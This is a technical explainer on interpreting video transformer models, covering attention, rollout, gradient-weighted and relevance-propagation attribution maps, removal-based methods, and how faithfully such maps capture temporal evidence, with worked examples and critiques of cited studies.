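# Interpretability of transformer video models: explanations made after training, explanations built in, and what they show about time

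## What is a video transformer, and what does it mean to explain one?

A video transformer is a neural network that cuts a clip into small pieces, turns each piece into a vector called a token, and relates the tokens to one another across space and time using an operation called attention. These networks identify the action in a clip, outline and track objects, help robots plan movements and, when joined to a language model, answer questions about what happened. The architecture derives from the transformer for machine translation and, more directly, from the Vision Transformer (ViT), which treats a still image as a set of square patches. In early 2021, two groups extended this idea to video within weeks of each other. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, and *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021)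 introduced the model of the same name.

Researchers who interpret video transformers want to know what an output depended on. A classifier could return the same label, "opening a door", whether it relied on the swing of the door, the order in which a shut door and an open door appeared, or a single frame with a hand on a handle. Anyone who has the weights can print every number, but TimeSformer has 121.4 million of them, and none comes with a description of what it does. Researchers therefore need methods for working out from these numbers what in the clip the output depended on.

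### One clip on its way through the network

A clip of a hand opening a door might have 16 colour frames, each 224 by 224 pixels. TimeSformer divides every frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each frame has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so the clip has 3,136. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned matrix maps them to the first vector of that patch's token.

Many later models instead cut the clip into tubelets, small blocks of pixels that can span more than one frame. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) and *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) both use blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side, which halves the count to 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. With single-frame patches, as Arnab and colleagues point out, only the transformer layers mix frames, whereas a tubelet mixes neighbouring frames in the first multiplication. A tubelet over a door edge moving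 left and one over the same edge moving right can therefore start out as different vectors, before any attention is applied.

Attention by itself ignores order. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change the result each one receives, so the network needs a position code for every token. TimeSformer adds a learned vector for each combination of place and frame. V-JEPA 2 uses rotary codes. It splits the feature dimension into three roughly equal segments, for time, height and width, and rotates each segment by an angle that depends on the token's coordinate along that axis. Apart from the order of frames inside a tubelet, these position codes are the encoder's only source of information about frame order.

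Next comes attention. From each token's current vector the layer computes three new ones with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stacked up for all tokens, these form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each row of $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot products of one token's query with all the keys, so a large entry marks a good match. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the products from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the row into positive weights that add up to one, and the multiplication by $V$ yields an average of the values under those weights. A token on the edge of the door in frame 9 might take 30 percent of its result from the hand in frame 4. Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, do this in parallel,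 and the layer combines their results.

The layer then adds the result to the token's vector. A small feed-forward network processes each token separately and adds its output too. After a dozen such blocks, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they can examine it at any depth. By the tenth block, a token that began as a patch of door frame may carry information from anywhere in the clip, so a heat map that shows the token's score on the door frame can mislead.

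TimeSformer has one extra token, the classification token, which corresponds to no pixels and collects information by attention. At the end, a small network turns this token's vector into a score for every action class. Other models average all the final tokens instead.

### Joint and divided attention

In joint attention, the model compares every token with all tokens in the clip. In divided attention, which Bertasius and colleagues chose for TimeSformer, each block first compares a patch with the patches at the same place in all frames, and then with the patches in its own frame. With $N$ patches per frame and $F$ frames, joint attention needs $NF+1$ comparisons per patch and divided attention needs $N+F+2$. The added 1 and 2 count comparisons with the classification token, which occur once in joint attention and in both steps of divided attention.

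| Scheme, 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels | Tokens from pixels | Comparisons per token | Links per head and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attention, single-frame patches | 3,136 | 3,137 | about 9.8 million |
| Divided attention, single-frame patches | 3,136 | 214 | about 0.67 million |
| Joint attention, two-frame tubelets | 1,568 | 1,568 | about 2.5 million |

Divided attention thus needs about a fifteenth as many links as joint attention, and the gap widens as frames are added. At 32 frames, joint attention over single-frame patches would need about 39 million links and divided attention 1.4 million. In the experiments of Bertasius and colleagues, the joint version ran out of GPU memory at 32 frames. The divided version was also slightly more accurate, but it has more weights (121.4 million against 85.9 million), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention pattern.

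Tracing a prediction works differently under joint and divided attention. Suppose the hand is at the left in frame 4 and the door's edge is at the right in frame 9. Under joint attention, a single attention weight can connect the two patches. Under divided attention, the information has to go from the left patch of frame 4 to the left patch of frame 9, and then across the frame to the edge, so no single weight captures the connection. One ViViT variant runs a complete transformer on each time step before a second transformer relates the resulting summaries, so no information passes between time steps until the first transformer has finished.

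### The models and datasets that researchers study

TimeSformer and ViViT are supervised classifiers, which learn from clips with action labels. Two more designs from 2021 are also supervised classifiers. MViT, from *Multiscale Vision Transformers* (2021), pools tokens and widens their vectors from stage to stage, so later tokens cover larger pieces of the clip. *Video Swin Transformer* (2021) confines attention to small space-time windows and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders.

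VideoMAE learns without labels. It hides 90 to 95 percent of the clip and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. The mask covers the same places in every frame, because otherwise the network could fill a gap by copying from the frame next to it. V-JEPA 2 also hides parts of the clip, but it predicts a representation of the missing part, computed by a slowly updated copy of its own encoder. Assran and colleagues, who trained it on more than a million hours of video, argue that this lets the model ignore detail nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and favour things like the path of a moving object. V-JEPA 2 has a successor, V-JEPA 2.1 (cited in *MotionJEPA*, 2026), but much of the recent interpretability work concerns V-JEPA 2. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares it with VideoMAE-v2, whose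 pixel loss directly rewards preserving visual detail.

A video language model places video tokens in front of the text tokens of a question and feeds the whole sequence to a language model. In the main model in *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025), 8 frames of 144 tokens each make 1,152 video tokens. The language model uses causal attention, which means that a mask stops each token from attending to later ones. A token in frame 5 can therefore draw on frames 1 to 4 but not on frame 6, and no video token can draw on the question, which comes after all of them. Any video information used in the answer has to pass forward to the question's tokens and on to the last position, where the answer begins. The encoders described above do not use a causal mask.

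Studies in this literature often use three datasets of labelled actions. Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 ten-second training clips in 400 classes. Something-Something v2 (SSv2) has about 169,000 training clips in 174 classes, which are defined by what happens to an object rather than which object it is, such as "folding something" and "unfolding something". UCF101 is older and much smaller, with about 13,000 clips in 101 classes. Choosing Kinetics-400 or SSv2 can change a study's conclusions. A TimeSformer without attention across frames was about one percentage point less accurate than one with it on Kinetics-400, but 23 points less accurate on SSv2.

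Other datasets test narrower abilities. For *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) used a game engine to make matched videos of possible and impossible events. In an impossible event, an object may vanish or a cube may turn into a cone. The two videos in a pair differ at a single breakpoint. On a harder version, *IntPhys 2* (2025), most models tested that year performed at chance, while people were almost perfect.

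TVBench is a set of multiple-choice questions for video language models, introduced in *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024). In its ten tasks, the wrong answers are plausible unless one knows the order or timing of events. For example, a question might ask whether the scene changed from the bus to the prison or from the prison to the bus. Random guessing yields 33.3 percent. The best model in the original evaluation, Tarsier-34B, scored 55.5 percent on the unaltered videos, 38.0 percent with the frames shuffled, and 27.2 percent, below chance, with the videos played backwards. Newer models score much higher. In the November 2026 update of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 87.35 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.71 percent.

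### What counts as an explanation

Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, surveyed the field and sorted its methods into post-hoc and ante-hoc. A post-hoc method analyses a model after training, without changing how it predicts. An ante-hoc model is designed so that its prediction passes through steps a person can read. Their standard example of an ante-hoc model is the concept bottleneck model, which first scores concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those scores. A user can correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes.

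The survey also shows how little of this had reached video at the time. Its section on inherently interpretable vision transformers covers two designs, ConceptTransformer and the B-cos transformer, and both are image models. The survey has only one paragraph on how video transformers handle time.

Karim and Wildes also distinguish local from global explanations. A local explanation concerns one output for one input. The most common form is an attribution map, which scores patches, frames or both by how much they contribute to an output, such as the label "opening a door" for one clip. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs, for example that a certain layer encodes the direction of motion regardless of what is moving. They apply the distinction only to post-hoc methods, but it also applies to built-in explanations. In a concept bottleneck, the concept scores for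 a clip are a local explanation, and the weights from concepts to classes are a global one.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, as opposed to what people find plausible. Researchers often offer evidence only that their heat maps are plausible. For example, Karim and Wildes describe a relevance propagation method whose maps matched the true outlines of objects better than the maps from several other methods. This helps if the goal is to outline objects, but if a model recognised zebras by the grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass and score worse on this test.

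Perturbation tests come closer. The experimenter removes the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and checks whether the model's output gets worse. Insertion and deletion scores measure this effect. For the deletion score, the experimenter removes parts in order of rank, records the model's confidence after each removal, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a clip has four regions and the confidence in "opening a door" runs 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 as they are removed. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area is 0.25. A map with the reverse ranking might produce 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and an area of 0.75. A lower deletion score is better. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher score is better. With both scores, a clip with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data,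 and the model's confidence may drop for that reason.

Attribution maps concern the input. To study the intermediate layers, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained on a model's internal activations to test what information can be read from them. Joseph and colleagues probed the residual stream at every layer, mostly with linear probes on the average of all tokens. They kept the probes simple so that a success would reflect information available in the representation rather than computation done by the probe. Because averaging can remove information about where and when something happened, they also used probes that keep the patches separate. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations or cutting attention links and checking whether the output changes.

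### Motion and appearance arrive together

All of these tools exist for still images too. Video adds the distinction between static information, which a single frame shows, and dynamic information, which only several frames together show. The door and the kitchen around it are static information, and the door's opening movement is dynamic information.

In practice, movement is hard to separate from what the individual frames show and the order they come in. *Chirality in Action* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025) collects pairs of actions that are roughly mirror images in time, such as "opening" and "closing" a door. Both videos show the same door in much the same positions, but a linear classifier using features from the image model DINOv2 could distinguish SSv2 pairs fairly well from a single frame at either end of a clip. The last frame of an opening, for example, tends to show an open door.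 Using more frames, up to about 16, helped considerably, and averaging the frame features instead of keeping them in order gave clearly worse results. DINOv2 processes each frame on its own and cannot represent movement, but a classifier given its features in order can still identify "opening" because the door is shut early and open late.

A model can correctly answer a question about motion, such as "opening or closing?", without necessarily representing motion. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) call this the coupling problem in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*. An object moving left always changes how the frames look, so a model can use features for "object here" and "object slightly further left" instead of a feature for leftward movement.

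An experimenter also can't remove the motion without changing something else in the clip. Freezing the clip on one frame stops the door but also removes every other position of the door. Shuffling the frames keeps all the positions but replaces a smooth swing with a jerky one that no real door makes. If an attribution map highlights the edge of the door in frame 9, the model may have used the edge's movement or the fact that the door is half open by then.

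## How are attention and gradients traced back to frames and patches?

Attention weights are the obvious place to start tracing a prediction to its sources, because the network already computes them and each one connects two tokens with a known patch and frame. In a classifier with a classification token, the simplest attribution map, called raw attention, averages that token's row of last-layer weights over the heads and displays the result over the frames.

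By the last layer, though, a token no longer stands for its own patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word of a sentence in turn, ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention weight. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth.

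### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back through all the layers:

$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12\,\bar A_l+\tfrac12\,I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1 .$$

Here $\bar A_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$ averaged over the heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which keeps the token's earlier vector, and rollout gives this connection the same weight as the result of attention. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a final token and sums over all paths.

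Take a clip of two frames, each with a left patch (the hand) and a right patch (the edge of the door). Call the tokens L1, R1, L2 and R2, with the number giving the frame. The first layer attends across time and the second within each frame, as in divided attention. Suppose two heads in the second layer give the link from R2 to L2 weights of 0.9 and 0.3, so the average is 0.6. With the other links averaged in the same way, and with rows for the receiving token and columns for the source in the order L1, R1, L2, R2, the matrices might be

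$$\bar A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0&0.4&0\\0&0.8&0&0.2\\0.8&0&0.2&0\\0&0.4&0&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0&0\\0&0&0.6&0.4\\0&0&0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Halving them and adding half the identity gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0&0.2&0\\0&0.9&0&0.1\\0.4&0&0.6&0\\0&0.2&0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0&0\\0&0&0.8&0.2\\0&0&0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},$$

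and their product is

$$\hat A_2\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.225&0.15&0.025\\0.08&0.81&0.02&0.09\\0.32&0.04&0.48&0.16\\0.12&0.14&0.18&0.56\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row is for the door edge in frame 2 (R2). It gives the hand in frame 1 (L1) a weight of 0.12, although neither layer connects those two patches directly. Information went from L1 to L2 in the first layer (0.4) and from L2 to R2 in the second (0.3), and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. For this patch, raw attention in the last layer would give frame 1 a total weight of 0, whereas rollout gives it 0.26. If the model averages its final tokens, averaging the four rows gives frame 1 a share of 0.58.

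In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped less in a sentiment classifier, where its correlation with importance scores computed from gradients was 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from a final token to each input. Attention flow agreed with gradients somewhat better than rollout did, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. For 12 layers and the 3,136 tokens of a 16-frame clip cut into single-frame patches, the growth rates alone imply about a hundred million times as much computation as rollout.

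*VidTr* (2021) applied rollout to a video transformer with separate spatial and temporal attention, and the temporal attention appeared to skip duplicated frames. For a clip of someone catching a fish, the rollout map highlighted the action, while a convolutional network that labeled the clip "sailing" had responded to the water and the people sitting behind. Such examples show only that a map is plausible.

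A more basic problem with using rollout to explain a label is that its formula does not include the class. The map for "opening a door" is therefore identical to the map for "closing a door", and evidence for a label looks the same as evidence against it. The formula also leaves out the value vectors, so a token with a weight of 0.6 gets full credit for that weight even if its value vector is close to zero and it contributes almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema themselves point out a further distortion in language models with causal attention, where early tokens receive more attention because later ones are masked. In a video language model, the first frames would be highlighted for that reason alone.

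### Does a large weight mean a large influence?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the general objection to treating attention weights as explanations. They studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the words and a single attention layer then weights its states. They argued that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and was about 0.1 on a newsgroup task. In one negative review the model put its largest weight on "waste", but other weights, concentrated on "was", gave practically the same output.

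In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They replied that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with all the others, while Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights for one text at a time without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

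They also tested whether the trained weights contain useful information. In one experiment, they gave the weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On hospital notes about diabetes, this classifier reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with the trained attention weights and 0.699 with weights it learned itself. It scored only 0.503 with alternative weights from a model trained to make similar predictions while attending elsewhere. On notes about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals. On two news datasets, making all the weights equal lowered the original model's score by less than one point, so attention could explain hardly any of its performance there.

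The most relevant result for video transformers is a control experiment in Jain and Wallace. Replacing the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlation on film reviews from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention ranks the inputs better when the states it weights don't yet contain information from other inputs. A video transformer mixes information across tokens in every layer, so it is closer to the recurrent network, and only experiments that remove frames or regions can show how poorly attention ranks the inputs in a particular model.

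### Weighting attention by gradients

One repair asks how much the class score would rise if a given attention weight were slightly larger. That is the gradient of the score $y_c$ for class $c$ with respect to the weight. Because attention outputs a weighted sum of values, the gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}}=g_i\cdot v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of the source token and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to what attention delivers to token $i$. The values are back in the calculation. So are the feed-forward layers further up, since $g_i$ has come back through all of them. A source with a value vector near zero now has a gradient near zero, however large its weight, and the sign shows whether the link favours the class or counts against it.

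Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average:

$$H^{lm}=A^{lm}\circ\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{lm}}\right),\qquad r_j=\operatorname{mean}_{l,m,i}H^{lm}_{ij}.$$

The circle means multiplication entry by entry, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score of token $j$, written $r_j$, is the average of the results over all layers $l$, heads $m$ and receiving tokens $i$. For example, a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 0.3 with a gradient of −2 contributes 0 because ReLU replaces the product, −0.6, with zero.

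Barkan and colleagues drop the negative gradients because the language model BERT has many tiny attention weights with negative gradients, which outweigh the few with positive gradients in a plain sum. Their ablation supports this. When they kept only the top fifth of the words in news articles, the classifier's F1 score was 0.921 with Grad-SAM's ranking and 0.778 with a ranking that included the negative products. The complete articles gave 0.942. Ranking by the positive gradients alone gave 0.911, so the attention weights added only about 0.01 in this test.

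Grad-SAM's map leaves out evidence against a class. If a shut door in the last frame lowers the score for "opening a door", the map is blank there. Karim and Wildes describe a related method, AttCAT, which combines token features, gradients and attention and keeps the sign. AttCAT was demonstrated on text models. Grad-SAM also averages over layers as if token $j$ in layer 10 still represented patch $j$, the mistake that rollout was meant to correct.

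### Carrying relevance from layer to layer

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with tracing across layers. They start from the output, with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, and work backwards using a procedure called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with relevance 0.9 received 4 from one input and 2 from another, they get 0.6 and 0.3. For a layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$ the rule is

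$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_jw_{ji}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'i}}\,R_i ,$$

restricted to the positive products $x_jw_{ji}$. The total is the same in every layer. Attention breaks this conservation because it multiplies two computed matrices, and residual connections can produce huge positive and negative relevances that cancel, so Chefer and colleagues rescale the results at both places. In each block $b$ they then multiply the relevance of the attention weights, $R^{(b)}$, by the gradients, keep the positive part, average over the heads and add the identity:

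$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\!\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}.$$

Multiplying these matrices through the blocks, as in rollout, gives a matrix whose row for the classification token is the map.

They tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with a deletion score based on accuracy instead of confidence. When they erased the most relevant pixels first, where lower is better, it scored 17.0 percent, against 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention. When they erased the least relevant pixels first, where higher is better, the scores were 54.2, 53.1 and 45.6, a modest lead over rollout. Its clearer advantage is that it produces a different map for each class when an image contains two objects. Using only the block nearest the output gave 18.0 and 52.4, so on these images most of the benefit came from weighting by gradients and relevance rather than from tracing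 through the lower layers.

Three months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped LRP and put the plain attention weights in its place:

$$E_l=\operatorname{mean}_h\!\left(\nabla A_l\odot A_l\right)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+E_lR ,$$

starting from $R=I$ and going up through the layers. Since $R+E_lR=(I+E_l)R$, this is rollout with gradient-weighted links. In the two-frame example, suppose the link from L2 to R2 has a positive gradient for "opening a door" and a negative one for "closing a door". The path from the first hand to the second door edge then counts in one map and disappears from the other. The same paper adds rules for attention between two sets of tokens, such as text and image.

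| Method | Specific to a class? | Traces mixing across layers? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | No | No | Earlier layers, values, feed-forward layers, sign of the evidence |
| Rollout | No | Yes, along attention links | Values, feed-forward layers, sign of the evidence |
| Grad-SAM | Yes | No | Negative evidence, mixing of tokens |
| LRP with gradients (Chefer, 2020) | Yes | Yes | Negative evidence |
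| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer, 2021) | Yes | Yes, along attention links | Negative evidence; values and feed-forward layers except through the gradient |

Gradients address only part of the objection to attention. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one weight while the others stay fixed, but softmax makes the weights in a row add up to one, so no weight can change alone. Gradients can also miss redundant evidence, which is common in video. If ten frames show the same open door and the model's score for the label has levelled off, slightly increasing the contribution of any one frame barely changes that score. All ten frames may then be rated unimportant, even though the label depends on them together.

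### Adding the frame axis

With joint attention, every token has a place and a frame, so any of these methods yields a map over time as well as space. Adding up a frame's scores gives that frame's importance. But the methods need a lot of memory. Each head in each layer has about 9.8 million attention weights per clip, so a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 1.4 billion. Storing them at four bytes each takes 5.7 gigabytes, and the gradients take as much again.

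Wang and Liu (2024), in *STAA*, avoid most of this by going back to raw attention. Their method, Spatio-Temporal Attention Attribution, reads the last layer's weights during the ordinary forward pass and needs no gradients. The score of a patch is its attention weight averaged over the heads, and the score of a frame is the average over its patches:

$$s_{p,t}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(L,h)}_{p,t},\qquad m_t=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}s_{p,t}.$$

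The resulting heat maps flickered from frame to frame and spread over the whole picture, so Wang and Liu set to zero every patch below its frame's mean plus one standard deviation. They ran both versions on TimeSformer with 12,000 clips from Kinetics-400, 30 per class, and compared them with two general methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimated the contribution of eight time segments by removing them in different combinations. LIME masked random parts of single frames 1,000 times and fitted a linear model to the results.

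| Method | Faithfulness score | Monotonicity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, time only | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME, space only | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA, raw | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
| STAA, with threshold | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

STAA's speed is a solid result, at 0.16 seconds on one graphics card, less than 3 percent of SHAP's time. The quality scores are harder to use. Wang and Liu define faithfulness as one minus the average change in the prediction after masking the 70 percent of regions ranked highest. A map that finds the decisive regions should therefore score low, yet they interpret a high score as a large change. If they computed what the formula states, the raw map did best and the thresholded one worst. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the share of the clip masked and the change in the prediction. Masking more of a clip usually changes the prediction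 more, whatever the order, so a random ranking could also score well. Wang and Liu also applied LIME to a separate image transformer, not to TimeSformer. STAA shares the limitations of raw attention, including giving the same map for every class.

Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Emoception*, wanted class-specific maps for a ViViT model that takes six seconds of gameplay and predicts whether the player's arousal will rise, fall or stay the same. The data come from 995 two-minute sessions in nine games, in which players rated their own arousal. LRP ran out of memory on this model. Instead, they averaged the attention weights and the gradients separately over the heads, multiplied the two averages, kept the positive part, added the identity, scaled each row to sum to one, and multiplied the resulting matrices through the layers. This is close to Chefer's second method, but averaging before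 multiplying can lose evidence. For example, if one head has a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of +1, and another has 0.1 and −1, the average gradient is 0 and the link is lost. Multiplying within each head first, then averaging the positive parts, would give 0.4.

Even so, the maps did well on the racing game Solid. Their deletion score was 24.0 percent (lower is better), against 47.0 for rollout and 49.8 for Grad-SAM. Masking the lowest-ranked tubelets first gave 93.9 (higher is better), against 86.9 and 84.7. Xia and colleagues report that their method also beat the others on the remaining eight games. Rollout, which traces attention without gradients, and Grad-SAM, which uses gradients without tracing, did about equally poorly on Solid. Their gap to Xia and colleagues' method was much larger than the one Chefer and colleagues had found on images. The model was right only about 61 percent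 of the time on Solid, so a faithful map will often explain a wrong answer.

Models with divided attention need another rule, because no single matrix covers the clip. Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerLens*, developed one for two soccer models, MatchVision and SoccerMaster. Chefer's second method, applied to each frame separately, gave them a spatial map $\mathcal H_t$ for frame $t$ but took no account of attention between frames. Their extension, Chefer-T, keeps an additional matrix $R_p$ for each patch position $p$, with one row and one column per frame. It starts as the identity and grows by the same update, now using the temporal attention at that position. The column for frame $t$ records how much that frame supplied to the others. Averaged over positions and receiving frames, it becomes a weight for the frame:

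$$w_t=\operatorname{mean}_{p,t'}R_p[t',t],\qquad \hat{\mathcal H}_t=\mathrm{MinMax}(\mathcal H_t)\cdot\frac{w_t}{\max_{t'}w_{t'}} .$$

MinMax stretches each frame's map to the range from 0 to 1. If the temporal links add 0.1 on average to frame 1's column and 0.7 to frame 2's, the totals are 1.1 and 1.7, including the 1 from the identity matrix. Frame 1's map then shrinks to 1.1/1.7, or about 65 percent, of its strength.

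To test the maps, Elsharkawi and colleagues had annotators draw boxes around the evidence in 200 half-minute clips, sampled at one frame per second and covering 13 kinds of event. In a throw-in, the primary evidence is the players throwing and receiving the ball. Looser categories include the referee's signal or a single box around both players. Even with every category counted, only 39 percent of MatchVision's heat and 37 percent of SoccerMaster's fell inside the boxes. The hottest pixel lay inside a box 44 percent of the time for MatchVision and 50 percent for SoccerMaster. For throw-ins, MatchVision's map highlighted the television graphics and players who had no part in the event. Still, MatchVision classified 62.5 percent of the clips correctly and SoccerMaster 66.0 percent.

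To assess the maps over time, Elsharkawi and colleagues compared the frames that a map marks as salient with the frames that contain boxes. The score is the number of frames in both sets divided by the number in either. MatchVision and SoccerMaster each scored about 15 percent. Surprisingly, SigLIP, a general image-text model without temporal attention, scored 29 percent. Adding temporal attention to Chefer's method improved the two soccer models' scores only slightly. They conclude that training on soccer labels teaches models to favour frames with broadcast cues over the event itself.

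That may be true, but these numbers only weakly support it. SigLIP named the event correctly in 7.5 percent of the clips, about the rate expected from guessing among 13 classes, so its good timing can't reflect good use of the evidence. The annotators found evidence in 2,209 of the 6,000 frames, so a map marking every frame as salient would score about 37 percent and beat all three models. The small gain from Chefer-T may also come from its formula. When the temporal links add 0.01 to one frame and 0.05 to another, the totals are 1.01 and 1.05, so the two frames get almost the same weight.

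### Why the right frame is not yet motion

If a map has none of these faults and correctly shows that "opening a door" depended on the door's edge in frames 8 and 9, we know when and where the evidence occurred. In the arousal study, Xia and colleagues saw heat concentrated in the later frames of rising-arousal clips, on enemies, bright flashes and sudden movements. All three appear on the map as warm patches, although an enemy or a flash is visible in a single frame and a sudden movement is not.

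The matrix $R_p$ contains temporal detail that the finished map loses when Chefer-T averages it. It shows that frame 9 drew on frame 8, but not what information passed between them, which could have been the door's displacement or just its colour again. With tubelets, some motion produces no temporal link. Each ViViT tubelet in the arousal study spans two frames, which receive the same score, so any movement between them falls within a single token.

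A toy case shows how two networks can combine evidence differently yet produce the same map. Let $a=1$ if the door is shut in the first frame and $b=1$ if it is open in the second, with each 0 otherwise. One network computes $y=ab$, which is 1 only when both facts hold. Another computes $y=(a+b)/2$, which adds them up separately. For a clip of a door opening, both output 1. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores of 1 and 1 for the first network and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, and scaling each map to its own maximum makes the two identical. But for a door that stays shut, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5. Even the first network does not detect movement, because it would also output 1 for a photograph of a shut door followed by one of an open door.

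## What does removing frames or regions show, and does it confirm the heat maps?

Changing the clip distinguished two toy networks that had the same heat map. Removal-based explanation applies this idea to trained models by removing part of the clip, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. The method needs no access to weights or gradients, so it works on any architecture, and it can also test heat maps made by other means. It is slow, though, since one explanation may take a thousand runs. The removed pixels must also be replaced with something, and the model responds to the replacement as well as to the removal.

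### Carrying image methods over to video

*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) divides the removal procedure into steps and uses them to adapt six methods to video. The experimenter cuts the clip into units, decides how many to remove at once and how many altered clips to run, chooses what replaces the removed units, and combines the model's outputs into one score per unit. Every pixel in a unit gets the same score, so the map can be no finer than the units. A grid of blocks is simple but cuts through objects. Superpixels, which group nearby pixels of similar colour across frames, fit objects better.

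A third option is to outline regions in the first frame and track them with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis (AOSA), a method from 2023, uses optical flow to move a covering patch along with the object. But a person who enters after the first frame has no region, tracking fails at cuts, and a region that lasts for the whole clip gives every frame the same score. In tests by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, AOSA's average deletion score was 0.40, worse than the 0.34 for a block that slides through space and time.

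For video, LIME blurs about half of some 200 superpixels at random in each of 1,000 runs. Its linear model is

$$f(z)\approx b+\sum_j w_jz_j .$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if region $j$ is visible and 0 if it is blurred, and the fitted weight $w_j$ is the region's score. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of model but weights the altered clips so that the $w_j$ approximate Shapley values, which are explained below. RISE hides random cells of a coarse grid, with soft edges, and scores each cell by the average output over the runs in which that cell was visible. Occlusion sensitivity slides a single block through the clip. LOCO blurs one region at a time, and the univariate predictors method blurs all regions but one.

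Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested these methods on TimeSformer and two convolutional networks, with 90 clips that all three networks classified correctly. The TimeSformer results were:

| Method | Removed in each run | Runs | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Hottest point on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About half the regions | 1,000 | 0.195 | 0.812 | 23% |
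| RISE | About half the cells | 1,000 | 0.228 | 0.754 | 33% |
| Kernel SHAP | Varying numbers of regions | 1,000 | 0.274 | 0.740 | 17% |
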